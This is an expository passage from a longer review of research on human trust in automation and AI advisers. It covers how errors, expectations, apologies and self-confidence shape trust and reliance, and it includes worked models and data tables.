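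A calculation shows why all-or-none thinking could be so damaging. Suppose that somebody believes a new machine is either in working order, and right 99.9 percent of the time, or broken, and right only half the time. She thinks there is a 95 percent chance that it works, which means that she expects it to be right about 97 percent of the time. Then it makes an error. Errors are 500 times more likely from a broken machine than from a working one, so the probability that it works falls to

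(0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.037

She now expects it to be right about 52 percent of the time. If its true accuracy is 85 percent, a single error has moved her from 12 points of overtrust to 33 points of undertrust. The sorting-office manager also started with a very high expectation, but she thought of accuracy as a matter of degree, and three errors lowered her estimate only to 90 percent.

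All-or-none thinking is sometimes reasonable. A pocket calculator that gives one wrong sum is probably broken, and its owner is right to throw it away. The same thinking misleads people when they apply it to machines that make judgements from incomplete information, such as a program that looks for soldiers in photographs. These machines will make some errors even when they work as designed.

The questionnaire had a weakness of its own. Gibson, Capiola and colleagues, who published a revision in 2023, report that it had poor *internal consistency*, which means that answers to questions about the same attitude did not agree closely enough. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of four questions measured in the same units, where *r* is the average correlation between pairs of questions, alpha is

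alpha = 4*r* / (1 + 3*r*)

If *r* is 0.5, alpha is 0.8, which most researchers would accept. If *r* is only 0.2, alpha is 0.5, and about half of the variation in people's scores is noise. That much noise makes real relationships look weaker, so a true correlation of 0.40 between all-or-none thinking and a perfectly measured loss of trust would appear as 0.40 × √0.5, or about 0.28.

Gibson and colleagues wrote new questions to measure both attitudes and tested them in two studies. The new scale was acceptably consistent, but it was about as good as the old one at predicting how trustworthy people found a system, whether they intended to rely on it, and whether they endorsed its use. So noise in the old scale was probably not the main limit on what it could predict.

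### High expectations without a fall

Three further studies found that people with higher expectations of automation trusted the machine more, which is evidence against the idea that high expectations lead to distrust. Two of the studies used a simulator of human-robot interaction. The third asked F-16 pilots about the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes control of the aircraft to stop it from hitting the ground. All-or-none thinking did not predict how much people trusted the machine.

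The first result is partly a matter of definition. Merritt and colleagues had already suggested that high expectations were close to a general readiness to trust machines, and people who are ready to trust machines will naturally report more trust in a particular one. But if high expectations usually ended in distrust, the link between expectations and trust should weaken or reverse among people who had seen the machine fail. How much we can conclude about the pilots from this depends on how often the system had failed when they used it.

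The second result may not contradict Merritt and colleagues' finding, because they measured how far trust fell after errors, whereas the three later studies related the schema to how much trust people had. Someone who believes that a machine either works or is broken may trust it fully until it fails.

*Trust in the Danger Zone*, a study of people who worked with a robot that assessed threats, complicates this reconciliation. It found that all-or-none thinking was among the most robust predictors of lower trust. The paper notes that robots in security and military work must often decide on incomplete information, so errors are likely. All-or-none thinking may lower trust mainly in work of that kind.

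### When the human is an expert

Rieger and colleagues tried to extend the perfect automation schema to AI and found nearly the opposite. In three online experiments, participants made ten decisions with advice. They decided whether to grant loans in the first experiment, estimated how much of a simulated X-ray might show malignant tissue in the second, and judged how reactive the contents of containers at a chemical plant were in the third.

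Each participant had one of three advisers: an AI based on neural networks, a conventional program with fixed rules, or an experienced colleague. The instructions described all three as more than 90 percent reliable. For half the participants, all ten recommendations were correct. For the other half, the seventh was obviously wrong. In the loan task, for instance, the adviser recommended a full loan for somebody with no job and large debts. At the end, participants rated their trust in the adviser from 0 to 100:

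| Task | Human expert | AI | Conventional program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 84.7 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
| X-rays | 82.6 | 65.7 | 69.6 |
| Chemical plant | 78.8 | 66.8 | 67.1 |

Participants trusted the human most in all three tasks. The failure reduced trust clearly in the X-ray and chemical tasks and slightly in the loan task, where the drop from 81.5 to 77.7 was just short of statistical significance. It did not reduce trust in the machines more than trust in the human. Rieger and colleagues call this pattern of lower initial trust in machines, with no greater loss of trust after an error, an *imperfect automation schema*.

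The results may differ from those of the soldier experiments because the machine was compared with a different kind of person. Dzindolet's students compared the detector with another student, whereas Rieger's participants had advice from an experienced colleague. People could, without contradiction, rank a machine above a novice and below an expert. Organisations more often choose between a machine and a trained professional, so the comparison with an expert is more useful in practice.

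People sometimes trusted the machines less without thinking them less accurate. In the loan experiment, participants rated the three advisers as equally reliable and followed their recommendations equally closely, but said they trusted the human more. They also thought the human took more responsibility for the advice, rating the human 5.1 on average on a seven-point scale, the AI 3.7 and the conventional program 3.4. When they said they trusted the human more, they may have meant that a colleague can answer for a bad recommendation.

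Participants' preference changed when they imagined being judged themselves. When asked whether they would want the same kind of adviser as the only judge of their own loan application, they gave average ratings of 3.9 for the conventional program, 3.7 for the AI and 2.8 for the human. All three ratings are below the scale's midpoint, so people were not keen on any of them as the only judge. Rieger and colleagues suggest that people who are being assessed care more about consistency and freedom from personal bias. A general belief that machines are inferior would not produce this reversal.

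These experiments have limits that affect what they can show about forgiveness. Each took about ten minutes, and participants may not have believed that a human colleague was advising them. Rieger and colleagues measured trust only once, at the end, so the figures for the groups that saw no errors show trust after ten correct recommendations rather than initial trust. They also excluded 77 of the 450 people assigned to see a failure, because they had followed the obviously wrong advice exactly. Some of these people may not have been paying attention, but others may have been the most trusting participants. Each experiment had enough participants to reliably detect small-to-medium effects, but could have missed a slight difference in forgiveness.

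However, later work by the same group supports the result. In *Imperfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Manzey and colleagues report that trust drops after a failure and slowly recovers as correct recommendations follow. The pattern is the same for human and AI advisers, but trust in the AI stays lower throughout.

When asked directly, participants in *Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality* (2024) said they were significantly less forgiving of robots than of humans or search engines. Yet after they had watched a robot make mistakes and acknowledge them, most trusted it as much as before or more. What people say about forgiving machines in general may not reliably predict how they treat a particular one. Rieger's comparison of separate groups, each rating only one adviser, is better evidence than such statements.

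Rieger and colleagues collected their data between November 2020 and April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. People who now use AI every day may start with more trust than those participants did. Higher initial trust alone would not change the finding about forgiveness.

### Expectations set too high or too low

Barg-Walkow and Rogers, in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, gave participants different expectations, whereas the experiments described so far compared people who already had different ones. Participants carried out two tasks at once with the help of automation that was 75 percent reliable. Each was told that it was 90, 75 or 60 percent reliable. One experiment lasted two days and the other four.

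At first, people expected the machine to be as reliable as they had heard. According to the perfect automation schema, the 90 percent group should have reacted worst, because the machine was 15 points less reliable than they expected. But after the first day, their estimates were statistically indistinguishable from its real reliability. The 60 percent group, who found the machine more reliable than they expected, kept underestimating it until the end of each experiment.

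People may notice a machine's errors more than its successes, whatever they expect of it. Each error would then correct an expectation that was too high but seem to confirm one that was too low. This explanation keeps the third step of the mechanism, in which errors stand out in memory, but doesn't assume that people expect machines to be perfect. If it is right, a designer who understates a machine's reliability to spare users disappointment may lead them to keep underestimating it.

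The underestimate had little effect on how much people used the automation. Use differed little between the groups and generally stayed the same or increased. According to research cited in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, automation can begin to do more harm than good when its reliability falls below about 70 to 75 percent, so an aid that really was only 60 percent reliable might have been worse than none. People who had heard the figure of 60 percent nevertheless used the aid about as much as the others, perhaps because they had a second task.

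The same paper reports that people often underestimate imperfect automation, and suggests the perfect automation schema as a possible cause. The results of Rieger and colleagues make that explanation doubtful. Their participants rated the advisers' reliability at an average of 85, 77 and 75 percent in the three tasks, although the advisers were right either 90 or 100 percent of the time. In the loan task, they rated the human adviser as low as the machines. People often seem to underestimate good advisers, and a belief about machines cannot explain why they underestimate a human expert.

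High expectations can even help people adjust their trust to a machine's reliability. In *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014), 225 people searched 200 X-ray images of luggage for weapons, with an automated aid whose reliability varied. The trust of those who expected automation to be trustworthy responded more strongly to changes in the aid's reliability, which Lee and See call good resolution. Their trust fell further when the aid got worse, as the schema predicts, but also rose further when it got better, which the schema does not predict. The difference between people with high and low expectations disappeared when the researchers changed what participants believed caused the errors.

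### The appeal of a near-perfect answer

Expectations of perfection could also turn people against machines. In *People reject algorithms in uncertain decision domains* (2020), Dietvorst and Bharti explain that people will risk a very bad forecast for the chance of a very good one because they care much more about the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one than about the difference between a bad forecast and a worse one.

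Suppose that the displeasure a person feels at a forecast is the square root of its error. A program is always wrong by 4 points, so the person's displeasure is always √4, or 2. A human expert is exactly right half the time and wrong by 9 points the other half. The expert's average error is 4.5, slightly worse than the program's, but the average displeasure is (√0 + √9) / 2, or 1.5. The person therefore prefers the expert and gets less accurate forecasts as a result.

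This person rejects the program because she is sure it will never be perfect, and she hopes the expert might be. She does not need to have seen the program fail, and learning that its errors are small would not reassure her. This account applies best to tasks where nobody can be consistently right, such as predicting share prices. Where a machine can be almost perfect, as in arithmetic, the same hope for perfection would lead people to choose the machine.

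This account does not fit the airline experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, where the model seemed the more likely of the two to be exactly right. The participants' reaction to its errors looks more like the harsh judgement that the perfect automation schema describes.

### Which version of the claim survives

People sometimes expect more of a machine than of a person, but the evidence comes mainly from comparisons with an untrained person. Rieger's participants trusted the machine less than they trusted an experienced colleague from the start. High expectations alone do not usually lead to undertrust. People who expected too much of the automation in Barg-Walkow and Rogers's study came to judge it accurately within a day, and Merritt and colleagues found no link between high expectations and loss of trust.

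The evidence supports a narrower claim, that an error is most likely to push trust below what a machine deserves when a person takes it as a sign that the machine does not work. This claim rests on the two studies by Merritt and colleagues and the threat-assessment study, which all relate questionnaire answers to trust. People who think in all-or-none terms may differ from others in ways that also affect trust, so a stronger test would directly change how people think about errors. Researchers could teach some participants that a good machine makes a predictable share of errors, show everyone the same mistakes by a machine and by an equally accurate person, and see which participants end up with less trust than the accuracy justifies.

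## How trust falls after a failure and recovers

To measure how far an error lowers trust and how long the damage lasts, researchers ask the same people to rate their trust repeatedly while a machine works, fails and works again, rather than only once at the end of the experiment. Trust usually drops sharply after a failure and recovers in smaller steps, as long as people keep seeing the machine's results.

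### The pasteurisation plant

Much of this research builds on an experiment that John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1992. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could operate by hand or leave to an automatic controller. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), each participant completed 60 trials over three days, the first ten as training, and rated trust from 1 to 10 after every trial. A pump stopped responding accurately on trial 26 and again on trial 40. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) adds that one fault lasted a single trial and the other affected every trial of a day.

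Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell steeply after the faults. Lee and Moray summarised the pattern in an equation, which Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give with its coefficients:

trust now = 0.57 × previous trust − 0.74 × fault now + 0.296 × previous fault + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × previous performance

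"Previous" means one trial earlier. Performance is a percentage of the best the plant could achieve. The fault score is 0 when the pump works and 1 to 4 when it does not. A score of 4 means the pump missed the operator's setting by about 35 percent.

Suppose performance is steady at 70 percent, nothing goes wrong, and trust has settled at 8.0. If the pump has the largest fault on the next trial and performance drops to 50 percent, trust falls to 3.8. If everything then returns to normal, trust regains most of the loss on the first trial, rising to 7.0, but climbs more slowly over the next three, to 7.4, 7.7 and 7.8.

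When a fault persists, trust also takes time to fall to its new level. If the pump stays faulty while the operator holds performance at 70 percent, trust falls from 8.0 to 5.0, then to 4.5, 4.2 and 4.1, and eventually to 3.8. Trust keeps falling even though the machine has not become any worse since the first faulty trial. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, likewise reports that both brief and continuing faults had effects "spread over several trials".

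The delay comes from the first term of the equation, which carries over 57 percent of the previous level of trust. Lee and Moray also tried adding events from two or three trials back, but according to Raeth and Reising this did not improve the fit. Older events therefore seem to affect current trust only through their effect on the previous level of trust.

The equation has separate terms for faults and performance, so a fault lowers trust even if the operator prevents any harm. In other experiments with a simulated industrial process, any sign of incompetence also reduced trust, even one that had no effect on the output. Distrust of one function of a component spread to its other functions, but not to an independent component.

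The instructions in the 1992 experiment may have tied trust to performance more closely than usual. Dekarske and colleagues point out that participants were instructed to assess the plant's performance by its predictability and dependability, as well as by their faith and trust in it. Without those instructions, people might have made more allowance for outside causes.

### Why an error costs more than a success earns

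Lee and Moray's participants met very few faults. Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether common failures would still outweigh successes. They showed 75 people 150 pictures, then gave them 40 memory tests. In each one, participants picked which of two pictures they had seen before, received a recommendation from an automated aid, and picked again. They learned whether their final answer was right and then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time.

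| First answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

An error by the aid lowered trust about three times as much as a correct recommendation raised it. Trust fell by 5.0 points when the aid talked people out of a right answer, but by only 3.7 when they ignored the same kind of bad advice. People judged the aid partly by how things turned out for them, which Yang and colleagues call *outcome bias*.

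Correct advice earned more trust when the person's first answer had been wrong. Yang and colleagues count this as a bias too, but it may be partly sensible, because an aid that gets a difficult picture right has shown more ability than one that confirms what the person already knew.

Trust can hold steady or rise even though a failure lowers it more than a success raises it, because a good machine succeeds much more often than it fails. With the gains and losses in the table, trust would hold steady if the aid were right about three quarters of the time. After the 40 tests, average trust was 57 for the aid that was right 70 percent of the time, 74 for the one at 80 percent, and 82 for the one at 90 percent.

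People may also change their behaviour faster after a failure than after a recovery. Raeth and Reising cite experiments by Victor Riley to support the idea that pilots switch automation off quickly when it fails and are slower to switch it back on when it works.

### A running count of successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe these changes with a simpler rule than Lee and Moray's. Each person keeps two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones, and

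trust = α / (α + β)

A success adds *w*_s to α, and a failure adds *w*_f to β. The rule is called the Beta model because α and β define a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1, and the formula gives the distribution's average.

A person with α = 8 and β = 2 has a trust level of 8/(8 + 2), or 0.80. Suppose a success counts for 1 and a failure for 3, weights invented for this example. One failure raises β to 5, and trust falls to 8/13, or 0.62. Each success after that adds 1 to α, so trust returns to 0.80 after 12 successes, when α is 20 and trust is 20/25.

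If the machine then fails again, trust falls to 20/28, or 0.71. The drop is only half as large as before, because the person has more experience to set against it. But recovery takes another 12 successes, because each success also moves trust less than it used to. In general, the number of successes needed to return to a level of trust *t* is

(*w*_f / *w*_s) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

At a trust of 0.90, the same person would need 27 successes to make up for one failure.

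In the model, people can also lose more trust from a failure than they gain from a success without being unfair to the machine. Suppose that a success and a failure each count for 1 and that trust starts at 8/10, or 0.80. A success raises it to 9/11, or 0.82, while a failure lowers it to 8/11, or 0.73, so the loss is four times the gain. Someone who expects a machine to be right 80 percent of the time learns little from another correct answer and more from an error. The ratio of about three in Yang and colleagues' data is therefore no larger than a fair observer of such a machine might produce. The comparison is rough because a rating of trust is not an estimate of accuracy.

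As with the sorting-office manager, the reaction is too harsh only if errors get extra weight. If the machine's reliability is *r*, trust settles in the long run at

*r* × *w*_s / (*r* × *w*_s + (1 − *r*) × *w*_f)

If people weigh successes and failures equally, their trust in a machine that is right 90 percent of the time settles at 0.90. If they weigh failures three times as heavily as successes, it settles at 0.75, and more experience will not raise it to 0.90.

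Guo and Yang fitted the weights separately to 39 people who had each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones. The drones looked for threats and were right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time. Most people had a larger failure weight than success weight, so they reacted more harshly than if they had counted failures and successes equally. The weights varied too much between people for any one pair to be typical. α generally started larger than β, which means most people began with a favourable view of the drones.

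When the model was given a new trust rating from each person every ten trials, its predictions were typically off by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. An adapted version of Lee and Moray's equation was off by about 10. In the equation, a fault of a given size has the same effect whenever it occurs, but most people's trust varied at first and then settled down.

Some people fitted neither description. Four of the 39 reported very low trust almost throughout, whatever the drones did, and others' trust swung widely. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) found the same groups among 45 people who searched 100 simulated houses with advice from a drone, and called them Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers. The disbelievers had lower expectations of automation than the other two groups, which is more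 evidence against the idea that distrust begins with high hopes. However, the researchers sorted people partly by how badly the model predicted their ratings, so the oscillators are partly defined by the model's poor fit and may have little else in common.

### When the failure comes, and what kind it is

In the Beta model, a failure lowers trust most when the person has little experience with the machine. The person in the example loses 18 points of trust if the machine fails at the start, but less than 3 if it fails after 100 successes. But the order of successes and failures doesn't affect the final level of trust, because the model calculates trust only from the total number of each.

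Lee and Moray's equation, by contrast, implies that the latest trials count most and that an early fault is almost forgotten after half a dozen normal trials. The better description may depend on whether the machine's reliability is changing. The drones in Guo and Yang's data had constant reliability, so every past trial was informative. When a machine deteriorates, a person who gives full weight to its long good record will be slow to notice.

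Dekarske and colleagues found signs that recent events affect trust more when performance varies. In their experiment, 80 people searched a grid for odd circles alongside programs that reported 20, 50 or 100 percent of what they found. When the programs' ability changed from trial to trial, a model that included the recent past predicted trust better than one based only on the current program's ability.

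Both the equation and the Beta model count a false alarm and a miss the same way, as one failure. In Bhat and colleagues' experiment, the drone could give a false alarm by advising a soldier to send an armoured robot into a house that contained no threat, which wasted about ten seconds. It could also miss a threat, which reduced the soldier's health by five points.

People have reason to react differently to false alarms and misses. Someone who has answered many false alarms will be less inclined to act on the next alarm, but can still relax when the machine is silent. After several misses, it makes sense to take every alarm seriously and keep checking when the machine is silent. A single trust rating can be equally low in both cases, so it would not show which way the person is reacting.

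It is hard to say in general whether misses or false alarms reduce trust more. The outcome bias that Yang and colleagues found suggests that a harmful miss should reduce trust more than a harmless false alarm. But when the event is rare, false alarms are far more frequent, as in the earlier example of an alarm with about a hundred warnings for every real fault. They are also easier to notice, because a person who answers a false alarm finds nothing there, while a miss may stay hidden until something breaks. Other differences between failures may also matter. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a paper on how robots should handle breakdowns, reports that failures of a robot's logic often damage trust more than other kinds.

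### Why distrust can last

In all these models, trust recovers only if people see the machine succeed. Suppose the person with a trust of 0.80 is a doctor, and a program advises her on which patients need a biopsy. She orders a biopsy on the program's advice only if her trust in it is at least 0.70. One failure lowers her trust to 0.62. Four successes would raise it above 0.70 again, but she no longer orders the biopsies that would reveal them, so her trust stays at 0.62 however good the program is.

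Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan analysed this trap with a mathematical model. As Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust* explains, the model describes a decision maker who supervises a machine through a long series of cases. She tries to make the best choice in each one and updates her opinion of the machine when she learns whether it was right. But she learns this only if she acts, for instance by ordering the biopsy. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that under some conditions she will never ignore the machine completely but will keep regularly overruling it indefinitely, even if it is better than she is. Their work is theoretical and had no participants, so it shows how distrust could persist but not how often it does.

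In this model, the doctor learns who was right only when she acts, whether or not she is following the machine's advice. If the program advises against a biopsy and she orders one anyway, she learns from the result whether the program was right. Unjustified distrust of its reassurances will therefore correct itself, but a doctor who wrongly distrusts its warnings orders no biopsy and does not discover her mistake. Too much trust can also last, because a doctor who accepts every reassurance does not discover the cancers that the program missed, at least until the patients fall ill. De Véricourt and Gurkan find that the decision maker sometimes wrongly comes to believe that the machine is better.

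Yang and colleagues' memory experiment offers some evidence that people learn from advice they reject if they can see the outcome. Participants who answered wrongly, received a correct recommendation and kept their wrong answer still raised their trust by 1.6 points. There were only two pictures to choose from, so participants who learned that they were wrong also knew that the aid had been right. A doctor who decides against a biopsy doesn't get this feedback.

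In one of Lee's experiments with the pasteurisation plant, operators monitored automatic controllers more often when they distrusted them. This would help them notice when a running controller performed well, but once they switched to manual control, they could see only their own results and not what the controller would have done.

An organisation can still check a machine's advice after people stop following it, provided the outcomes become known anyway, as with share prices or the weather. It can record the advice in every case and compare it with what happened. This is much harder in medicine, because doctors cannot justify a biopsy only to check a program's advice.

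### Apologies, denials, explanations and promises

Robots can also respond to their own failures, and researchers have tested whether this restores trust sooner. In examples from *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), a robot that has taken a parcel to the wrong room might explain, "I mixed up the room numbers, causing the wrong delivery." It might instead apologise and promise to do better, saying, "I'm sorry for the mistake. I'll make sure it doesn't happen again." A robot can also deny responsibility for the failure.

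Denial is usually the worst way for a robot to respond to a failure. According to *WSM-Aware HRI*, an apology that accepts blame can lead to more trust than a denial, and in some conditions a denial leads to less trust than no response at all. If a robot makes a promise and breaks it, trust falls more sharply than when a robot that gave a simpler response fails again.

Innovation Toronto reports that 240 participants in a study by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert worked with a robot that made repeated mistakes and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. After three failures, none of these responses had fully restored people's belief in the robot's ability or integrity, according to *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023). Apologies, explanations and promises had become about equally effective, and denials were consistently the least effective.

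This may be a reasonable response rather than a failure of repair. People who have seen a robot make the same kind of mistake three times have good evidence that it will do so again, and an apology doesn't change that. If an apology did restore trust completely, the result would be overtrust. Esterwood similarly concludes that a robot should master a task before anyone tries to repair trust in it. But he also warns, in *Robot*, a University of Michigan press release on the study, that a robot that has really improved may not get the chance to show it. This is the learning trap again, and words might help here by persuading people to give the robot another try.

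How well a robot's words repair trust also depends on what people think of it. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, summarises another study by Esterwood and Robert, in which apologies worked better when people saw the robot as capable of emotion, and explanations worked better when they thought it had intentions. But *Rethinking Trust Repair* reports that people thought a human-like robot had less integrity than a machine-like one when both offered the same apology, denial or promise.

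In a December 2025 paper, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, tested an apology with a face. Thirty students worked with a four-legged robot that carried a small screen and a speaker. In one task it fetched foam bricks for a wall, and in the other it counted the bricks left in storage. After a success it displayed a happy face. After a failure it displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 100 at each stage:

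| Task | After success | After failure | After apology | After a pause to reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching bricks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 65.2 |
| Counting bricks | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 61.0 |

Participants regained 44 percent of the trust they had lost in the fetching task and 38 percent in the counting task. After the apology in the fetching task, ratings of the robot's warmth and communication rose above their level at the start of the experiment, but ratings of its competence recovered only partly.

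Naderi and colleagues report that the gain faded fastest among participants aged 18 to 24. Among the five people with the most negative attitudes to robots, the apology in the fetching task lowered trust further. Both groups are too small for firm conclusions. A greater problem is that every participant received the apology. Trust might have risen somewhat without it, because time had passed or because the researchers asked again, so the 44 and 38 percent cannot be credited to the sad face and the apology alone.

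## Confidence in oneself and the wish for control

People decide whether to rely on a machine partly by comparing it with themselves. Someone who thinks a machine is good may still do the job herself because she thinks she is better, and an observer who sees only her choice could mistake her self-confidence for distrust. People also want some control over the result, and they accept a machine's forecasts much more often when they can change them, even slightly.

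### Trust minus self-confidence

In later experiments with the pasteurisation plant, published in 1994, Lee and Moray asked operators to rate both their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in running the plant by hand. The operators' use of automatic control depended on their trust minus their self-confidence.

Suppose two operators both rate their trust in a pump's controller at 7 out of 10, but the first rates her confidence in manual control at 9 and the second at 4. Trust minus confidence is −2 for the first operator and +3 for the second, so we would expect the first to run the pump by hand and the second to leave it to the controller. If a fault then lowers both operators' trust to 5, the differences become −4 and +1, so neither has a reason to switch.

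Lee reports that a statistical model based on operators' trust, self-confidence and individual biases accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 percent of the variation in their use of the plant's three automatic controllers. The model also worked in another experiment with different faults, where the operators' biases matched their general attitudes to automation.

But Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) point out in *A Framework of Automation Use* that operators who had set part of the plant to manual or automatic control were unlikely to change that setting during the session, even after a failure, although switching was easy. Some operators tended to use manual control and others automation. The model's success may therefore owe a good deal to lasting differences between operators, and less to moment-to-moment changes in trust.

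If people decide whether to rely on a machine by comparing it with themselves, they can reject a better machine without underrating it. Suppose a doctor knows that a program diagnoses 85 percent of cases correctly. She diagnoses 80 percent correctly but believes she gets 90 percent right. She judges the program accurately, yet she will overrule it and make more mistakes as a result. More information about the program would not help her, but a record of her own errors might. *Knowing About Knowing*, a 2023 paper, argues that people's illusions about their own competence can stop them from relying on AI systems appropriately.

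### Effort and stakes

Dzindolet and colleagues built a general framework around this comparison. They define the *perceived utility* of an aid as how reliable a person thinks it is compared with how reliable she thinks she is without it. Both estimates can be wrong. People often expect a great deal of automated aids, but they also tend to overestimate themselves. In some research, for example, people were overconfident in negotiations and overestimated how many tasks they could finish in a given time.

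Under this framework, a person who believes she is right 85 percent of the time has no reason to rely on an aid whose accuracy improves from 70 to 80 percent, but she may start relying on it when it reaches 90. Dzindolet and colleagues use this to explain why greater machine reliability increased reliance in some experiments but not in others. The explanation is hard to test unless researchers also measure how accurate people think they are, because without that measurement it could account for either result.

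People also weigh the effort of doing a task themselves. The framework predicts that they will use automation more when they are tired, bored or busy with other tasks, or when they think the aid is so good that their own work is unnecessary. In one of the flight-simulation studies by Parasuraman and colleagues, participants who had two other tasks to perform by hand relied too much on the automation, while those who had nothing else to do monitored it well enough.

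The predictions about stakes are less clear. According to the framework, people work harder when success matters more, so they rely less on the aid. Dzindolet and colleagues cite interviews in which Gulf War soldiers said they had turned off their automated systems. But the researchers also predict that larger rewards would have made students in their own experiments less likely to reject a better aid. A larger reward could have either effect, because it gives people reason both to take more care over their own answers and to choose the more accurate source. The experiments did not vary the size of the reward, so they cannot show which effect is stronger.

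### Choosing whose answers count

In the soldier-detection studies where students answered before seeing the contrast detector's verdict, some students learned at the end how many errors they and the detector had made. Each student then chose whether to be paid for her own answers or the detector's on ten trials that the researchers would pick at random. Each correct answer earned 50 cents in cafeteria coupons.

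Most students chose their own answers. In one study, 67 percent did so after learning that the detector had made half as many errors as they had. In another, 81 percent did so even though feedback showed that the detector had done far better. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues later published this research as three experiments with nearly 275 students, all at the same university.

Choosing their own answers cost the students little. A student who was right on 80 percent of the slides could expect $4.00 in coupons from her own answers, compared with $4.50 from a detector that was right on 90 percent. The experiments show that most students would give up a small sum to rely on themselves, but they don't show how many would do so if a mistake were expensive.

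The students also explained their choices in writing. In one experiment, 23 percent said that they trusted the detector less than they trusted themselves. Students who had learned that they and their aid had made about the same number of errors wrote, in 71 percent of their explanations for relying on themselves, that the aid would not earn them more. These students were right, and their choice was not disuse. When a machine is only as accurate as a person, she gains no accuracy by handing over the task, so even a slight preference for doing it herself can decide her choice.

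Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that such a preference comes partly from wanting to feel in control. Some students felt a moral obligation to rely on themselves, and one wrote that being paid for her or his own performance "seems more 'fair' to me." Of the students whose aid was the previous participant, 44 percent gave reasons of this kind, compared with 17 percent of those whose aid was the detector. Because students gave these reasons more often for rejecting a human's help than for rejecting a machine's, the reasons are not evidence of distrust in machines.

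In a follow-up study, disuse fell somewhat when students received feedback on the detector's superior performance after each slide, at the end, or both. This fits the idea that people partly misjudge their own ability, although the students also learned more about the detector from the feedback.

### When the machine answers first

Students relied on the detector much more when they saw its verdict before giving their own. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute this to *automation bias*, a term Mosier and Skitka introduced in 1996 for using a machine's output as a shortcut instead of searching and checking for oneself. A student who sees a photograph for less than a second and then the word "present" already has an answer and may not try hard to recall the picture, while a student who has to answer first cannot take this shortcut.

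In a 1994 study by Layton, Smith and McCoy, many pilots who received a poor flight plan from an automated aid explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received no plan.

Dzindolet and colleagues considered misuse the greater problem when the verdict came first, because the students' error rate was 0.27 on slides that the detector got wrong and only 0.13 on the others. But a good detector makes few errors, so there are few chances to follow it into one. If the two rates apply to a detector that is right 90 percent of the time, then in 100 slides a student makes

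10 × 0.27 + 90 × 0.13 = 2.7 + 11.7 = 14.4 errors

Copying a detector that is right 90 percent of the time would have led to only 10 errors in 100 slides. Most of the student's errors occur on slides where the detector was right, so she would do better to rely on it more. With a detector that is right 60 percent of the time, she makes 10.8 + 7.8 = 18.6 errors, far fewer than the 40 she would make by copying it. The calculation is rough because the published rates combine students' answers with their confidence. Still, it suggests that students who saw a very good detector's verdict first may have relied on it too little, even though it influenced them.

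Other research also finds that people make poor use of accurate aids. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley studied how people work with aids that are right 93 percent of the time. They note that people with automated aids often perform worse than they would if they combined the aid's judgement with their own in the statistically ideal way.

The two soldier-detection procedures also differed in more than the order of the answers. Students who answered first later made a single choice between their own answers and the detector's, while students who saw the detector's verdict first could decide on each slide whether to follow it. The researchers measured the first group's reliance by that final choice and the second group's by errors on individual slides. To isolate the effect of order, an experiment would have to change the order and keep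 the measure the same.

People who answer first do not always reject a machine's advice. Participants in the experiments by Logg and colleagues also made their own estimates first, then moved almost halfway towards the algorithm's advice about a man's weight. They could revise each estimate as much as they liked, whereas Dzindolet's students had to accept or reject all of the detector's answers. That all-or-nothing choice may have contributed as much as answering first to the students' reliance on themselves.

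People may therefore rely little on a machine for reasons other than distrust. They may be confident in themselves, want to be paid for their own work, or be responding to the terms on which the experiment offered the machine's help.

### Forecasts that people may adjust

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested what happens when people can modify a model's forecasts. Participants used nine facts about each of 20 high school students to predict the student's percentile rank, from 1 to 100, on a standardised maths test. They could use a statistical model's forecasts instead of their own, and they knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. More accurate forecasts earned a larger bonus.

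In the first experiment, with 288 people in a laboratory, 32 percent chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76 percent chose it. When they could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts with their own, 73 percent did.

The second experiment, with 816 people online, varied the size of the permitted adjustment:

| Largest permitted adjustment | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
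|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

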